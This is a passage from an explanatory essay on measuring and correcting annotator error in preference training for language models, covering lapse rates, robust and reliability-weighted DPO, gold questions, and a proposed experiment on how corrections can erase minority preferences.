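Alternatively, a researcher could ask human annotators to choose on behalf of someone who wants the shortest accurate reply. The necklace pair would then have a right answer, and unlike the science essay test, such an item could be as long and as closely matched as the real comparisons. But applying someone else's rule is a different task from choosing by one's own taste. It may be harder, because the annotator has to keep the rule in mind, or easier, because anyone can see which reply is shorter. If it is easier, the fitted β will be too high for the annotator's own preferences, and according to Ghosal and colleagues' analysis, overestimating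 β is more harmful than underestimating it.

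## Putting measured error rates into preference training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, one of the first large demonstrations of training from human comparisons, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on contractors' choices between clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and the contractors took an average of three to five seconds per pair. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers were random, because people have a constant chance of making an error even when one clip is far better than the other. Control items could have provided a measured rate instead.

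### Lapses and close calls in one formula

Adding a lapse rate to the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P = (1 − λ)σ(βΔ) + λ/2,

where P is the probability that the annotator chooses the better reply, Δ is how much more that reply is worth to them, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x). The rationality coefficient, β, covers errors on close calls, and the lapse rate, λ, covers errors that are equally common at any gap.

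The lapse rate limits how much a single odd label can affect training. With β at 1 and reply A six points ahead, a lapse rate of 10 percent raises the probability of a vote for B from one in 400 to about one in 20. The loss for that vote (the negative logarithm of its probability) falls from 6 to about 3, and stays close to 3 even if A's lead grows. One slip is then much less likely to distort other scores, the way a single blink distorted Wichmann and Hill's curve.

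On a pair as easy as a science essay against a text about a cruise, σ(βΔ) is practically 1. An error rate of 5 percent then implies a lapse rate of 10 percent, but gives almost no information about β. To estimate β, the researcher needs harder pairs with known differences in value. The table shows what would happen if λ were 10 percent and β were 1.25.

| Known lead of the better reply | Share who choose it | β we would infer if we ignored lapses |
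|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 75% | 1.10 |
| 3 points | 93% | 0.86 |
| 6 points | 95% | 0.49 |

Doubling β would raise the first share to 88 percent but leave the last at 95 percent. Control items of a single difficulty can't separate the two kinds of error. If people err on 5 percent of three-point pairs, they may lapse 10 percent of the time and otherwise never err, or never lapse and have a β of about 1. A researcher needs several levels of difficulty, just as a perception experiment needs several strengths of stimulus.

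Measuring β is mainly useful when it differs between annotators or types of question. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses β to represent an annotator's ability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets β vary with the context, but has to fix part of its formula in advance, because choices alone can't separate β from differences in value. Graded control items could provide that fixed part, as assigned goals did in the reward-learning experiments.

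### Correcting for flipped labels in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one, using each reply's change in probability since the start of training as its score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted this method to labels that flip at a known rate, ε. If L(chosen, rejected) is the ordinary loss for a label, their robust loss is

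[(1 − ε)L(chosen, rejected) − εL(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, suppose a careful annotator would choose A. Write L_A for the ordinary loss when the label says A, and L_B for the loss when it says B. The label says A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the average robust loss is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L_A − εL_B] + ε[(1 − ε)L_B − εL_A]} / (1 − 2ε).

The two L_B terms cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L_A / (1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, the result is L_A, the loss that the correct label would have produced. The robust loss is therefore unbiased when ε is correct. The same argument works for training a reward model.

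Chowdhury and colleagues show that, at a flip rate of ε, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO would need without flipped labels. That is 23 percent more at a flip rate of 5 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

The researchers tested robust DPO on film reviews, using a program that rates how positive a text is in place of a human annotator. They dropped pairs with nearly equal ratings, then flipped 40 percent of the remaining labels. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO produced reviews with an average rating of 0.88, while robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO with correct labels. Correcting a reward model in the same way raised the rating from 0.78 to 0.94. The gain was smaller on human comparisons of chatbot replies, with ε set to 0.1. Robust DPO improved a Llama 2 model's win rate by 51 percent over its starting level, compared with 46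 percent for ordinary DPO.

The film-review test was favourable to the correction because every pair had a right answer and the researchers chose the flip rate themselves. They acknowledge that in practice they tune ε by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data left out of training.

### How a correction can erase a minority

Suppose 80 percent of annotators truly prefer reply A to reply B, and 5 percent of labels flip. The share of labels for A is then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 77 percent. With ε set to 0.05, the robust loss in effect counts each label as 1.056 votes for the chosen reply and −0.056 votes for the other. Over 100 labels, the votes total 80 for A and 20 for B, which matches the true split.

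If the developer instead assumes that everyone should prefer A, and treats all 23 dissenting labels as errors, ε is 0.23. Each label then counts as 1.426 votes for the reply it chose and −0.426 for the other. A gets 100 votes and B gets none, so the correction has removed the sincere preferences of the 20 percent who prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80 percent preference corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, but no finite lead corresponds to 100 percent, so training would keep pushing the scores apart until something else stopped it.

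Liu and colleagues cite several papers for the claim that preference noise exceeds 20 percent in many datasets. A developer could easily use a figure like that as the error rate ε. But if the figure comes from disagreement between annotators, it includes minority preferences, and using it as ε would remove them.

Cross-validation on ordinary labels may not reveal a wrong flip rate, because rates of 5 percent and 23 percent can fit the same labels equally well. Pairs with high agreement narrow the range. If 98 percent of labels on some pairs favour one reply, a uniform flip rate can't be above 2 percent. Researchers can add known-answer items to obtain such pairs.

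Overcorrecting also hurts predictions much more than undercorrecting in this example. We can measure this with the same logarithmic loss as in training, applied to predictions of careful annotators' choices. A model that correctly predicts an 80 percent preference for A has an average loss of 0.500. Leaving the labels uncorrected and predicting 77 percent raises the loss only to 0.503, but overcorrecting to 99 percent raises it to 0.93. All three models rank A first, so a test that counted only correct rankings would not distinguish them.

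Control items that are too easy therefore do limited harm here. If they gave a flip rate of 2 percent when the true rate was 5 percent, the developer would estimate the preference for A at 78 percent. Overestimating the flip rate is more worrying. Correcting for the rate of about 15 percent that Clayton and colleagues found with repeated conjoint choices would raise the observed 77 percent to 89 percent. That would be right if all the reversals were slips, but too high if some people sincerely wavered.

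With enough data, random flips at a constant rate below one half mainly make preferences look weaker than they are, because they don't change which reply most labels favour. Correction can still be worthwhile when flips are common or data is limited. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 10 percent increase in flipped labels reduced a model's win rate by 30 percent.

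### Flips that depend on the item

A single flip rate can also distort comparisons between types of question. Suppose 80 percent of careful annotators prefer A on both short and long pairs, but labels flip 5 percent of the time on short pairs and 20 percent on long ones. A will then receive 77 percent of the labels on short pairs and 68 percent on long ones. If a developer corrects both with the average flip rate of 12.5 percent, the estimates become 86 percent and 74 percent. The developer would wrongly conclude that people have weaker preferences about long replies.

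Xu, Ye and colleagues therefore estimate a separate flip probability for each pair. Their formula uses the length of the replies, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the scores the model gives them. For each measure, it includes the two replies' average and the difference between them. They alternate between updating this formula and training the language model. If the estimated flip probability rises above one half, the method can treat the label as reversed.

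The researchers tested the method by simulating flips that depended on these features, with up to 40 percent of labels flipped. They let the method use only length, so that it could not match the source of the flips exactly. At 40 percent, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained with the method matched 79 percent of the original labels on new pairs, compared with 65 percent for ordinary DPO and 64 percent for robust DPO. Robust DPO probably did badly because nearly every label was wrong in certain types of pair and almost none were wrong in others.

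As in the film-review test, the researchers first removed pairs with close scores, which left few sincere disagreements that the method could misclassify as errors. The necklace pair, with its long and short replies, would be a harder case because the method could attribute disagreement about it to a high flip rate. It could then discount votes for the less popular reply, even though those votes came from a taste for detail.

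*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) instead gives every label its own weight. The method uses a label as given when its weight is 1, ignores it at one half, and reverses it at 0. A penalty keeps each weight at 1 unless the trained model clearly contradicts the label.

Luo and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true preference, so they could measure how far the learned preference's direction was from the true one. The direction represents the relative importance of features such as accuracy and tone. They flipped labels at random in one set of tests and tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference in another. The table gives the average errors in degrees for flip rates between 10 and 40 percent.

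| Method | Random flips | Flips tied to an irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Training on correct labels | 9° | 9° |
| Ordinary DPO | 22° | 34° |
| Robust DPO | 22° | 34° |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 22° | 32° |

Robust DPO improved the estimated strength of preferences but not their direction. The weighted method helped only slightly when the flipped labels followed the irrelevant feature. Annotators who skim might similarly pick whichever reply has bullet points. The model would learn that people like bullet points, and would then use that mistaken preference to estimate how reliable other labels are. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can stay near a wrong answer if training starts there.

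They also trained a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, an AI-labeled dataset, after flipping 10 to 30 percent of the labels at random. They used a separate reward model to compare its responses with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels, so a 50 percent win rate would be a draw. As the share of flipped labels increased, the win rate fell from 46 to 35 percent for ordinary DPO and from 49 to 40 percent for robust DPO, even though robust DPO was given the true flip rate. The weighted method stayed between 53 and 55 percent, about the same as the best competing method.

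But the weighted method was not very good at finding the flipped labels. It down-weighted about 30 percent of them and 11 to 13 percent of the others, and at least half of the labels it down-weighted had not been flipped. It also scored 53 percent when the researchers flipped nothing. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than undoing their flips, perhaps from giving less weight to labels that are hard to predict. With human annotators, those labels could include minority preferences, and a judge that reflects majority taste would not penalise the model for losing them.

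Luo and colleagues calculate how well any method could detect a flipped label when a pair has only one label. If a careful annotator had an 80 percent chance of choosing A, and flipped and correct labels were equally common, even a method given that probability would be wrong 20 percent of the time. They add that estimating partial reliability for individual pairs takes either repeated labels, which repeated items would supply, or additional assumptions.

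The error rate may also depend on the combination of annotator and subject. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict annotators' inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms from their demographic and psychological characteristics, and found almost no relationship. They conclude that inconsistency is not a stable personal trait. This conclusion is tentative because their measure partly reflects real differences between prompts. Still, it is a reason to be careful about applying a person's error rate on science questions to their answers about grief.

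### Error rates from control items

No published study seems to have estimated λ, β or ε from control items and used the estimate to train a reward model for a language model. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, left estimating the annotator's irrationality to future work. Later methods, which Horter and colleagues review, vary β with the type of feedback or the annotator's expertise. Companies may have tried control items privately. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists agreement with the designers' gold labels as one way to validate annotations, but notes that technical reports often don't fully explain such choices.

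The closest study is *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025). It models an annotator's commitment as either the probability of careful judgement or a version of β, and proposes estimating that commitment from gold questions. But it uses the estimate to decide who gets a bonus, and does not put it into training. Its theory also predicts that annotators who know about the bonus will reduce their effort until they are close to the pass mark, so the error rate would partly reflect the payment scheme.

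Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend gold questions that have clear answers and look like the ordinary comparisons. They find these by selecting the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched more than 90 percent of the human labels for its most certain tenth of pairs. They tested 90 people on Prolific with either these questions or instructions such as "Please select the first option". People who got all the selected questions right were more accurate on the other comparisons than those who missed at least one. This gap was larger than the corresponding gap for the instructions.

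This supports using realistic gold questions to find careful annotators, but it doesn't establish that every error is a mistake. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with existing labels, so someone with unusual tastes could do badly on both gold and ordinary questions. If 5 percent of careful people sincerely reject the reward model's favourite, a developer who used the gold questions to set ε would start with an estimate about 5 percentage points too high.

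*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusts a reward model's scores for individual annotators, but learns the adjustment from their ordinary ratings rather than from control items. For each of 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset, Raj fitted a line that converts the model's score into that person's rating, then moved each line towards the average to allow for the small amount of data. This reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale but left the ranking of replies essentially unchanged. If a person's line is flat, their ratings hardly follow the model's scores, either because they were careless or because they were careful and disagreed with the model.

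Moving individual estimates towards the average would also help with control items. Suppose annotators have an average error rate of 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between people, and one of them gets 2 of 20 control items wrong. The method weights that person's own result by

variation between people / (variation between people + sampling variation),

where both are variances. The weight is 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.0024), or about 0.4. The estimate for this person is therefore 7 percent, between their own 10 percent and the group's 5 percent. A developer could use 7 percent as that annotator's ε with less risk of overcorrecting because of one unlucky answer.

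### An experiment that would test the idea

Suppose a developer recruits 1,200 annotators to judge 200 pairs of chatbot replies each, and randomly assigns them to four equal groups. Control items, which have known answers, make up 0, 5, 10 or 20 percent of the pairs, depending on the group. The developer can then test whether the control items change people's answers on the other pairs. If the 20 percent group chose shorter replies on those pairs more often than the group without control items did, the control items would be the likely cause.

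The known-answer items should vary in difficulty. A writer could take an accurate reply and make copies with one, two, four or eight factual errors, then add a few off-topic replies. The off-topic replies would provide an estimate of λ, and the others would show how quickly annotator mistakes become rarer as the number of factual errors grows. This would measure β per factual error, so applying it to differences in tone would need a further assumption. If the two replies were otherwise identical, annotators would have no reason to prefer the inaccurate one, but the task would be unlike an ordinary comparison. Rewording one reply would make the task more realistic, but someone might then sincerely prefer the less accurate version.

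The developer should also vary the length and formatting of the wrong replies. If annotators choose the wrong reply 4 percent of the time when it is shorter and 12 percent when it is longer, their careless mistakes favor longer replies.

Every group, including the one without known-answer items, would judge ten of its ordinary pairs twice, with the sides switched and at least 20 other pairs in between. If the known-answer items show a flip rate of 5 percent, errors alone should produce reversals on 9.5 percent of repeats. A reversal rate of 25 percent would mean that annotators make more errors on real comparisons, or that their preferences change between viewings. The developer could then show annotators their conflicting answers and ask whether one was a mistake.

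The developer would next train several reward models on the same ordinary labels. One would use no correction, and another would use the fixed 10 percent lapse rate from Christiano and colleagues. Others would use error rates measured on the known-answer items, measured on the repeats, or fitted to the labels themselves. A further comparison should give annotators with and without control items the same budget, because those without them can label more real pairs.

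To find out which model best matches people's considered preferences, the developer needs new, careful judgements. Other people from the same pool could judge a separate set of pairs without time pressure, judge them again a few days later, and resolve any conflicts between their two judgements themselves. They should not see gold answers, because they could learn from them what the developer wants. For each pair, the developer would record the share of people who prefer each reply and score the models on how well they predict that share. The results would be especially important for pairs where 10 to 30 percent of these careful judges prefer the less popular reply.

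If the error rate from known-answer items predicted these pairs best, that would be good evidence for the transfer assumption. If the rate from repeats did better, the known-answer items were probably too easy. If a correction ranked more pairs correctly than the uncorrected model but predicted the minority's share less well, it would have removed some sincere preferences along with the mistakes.
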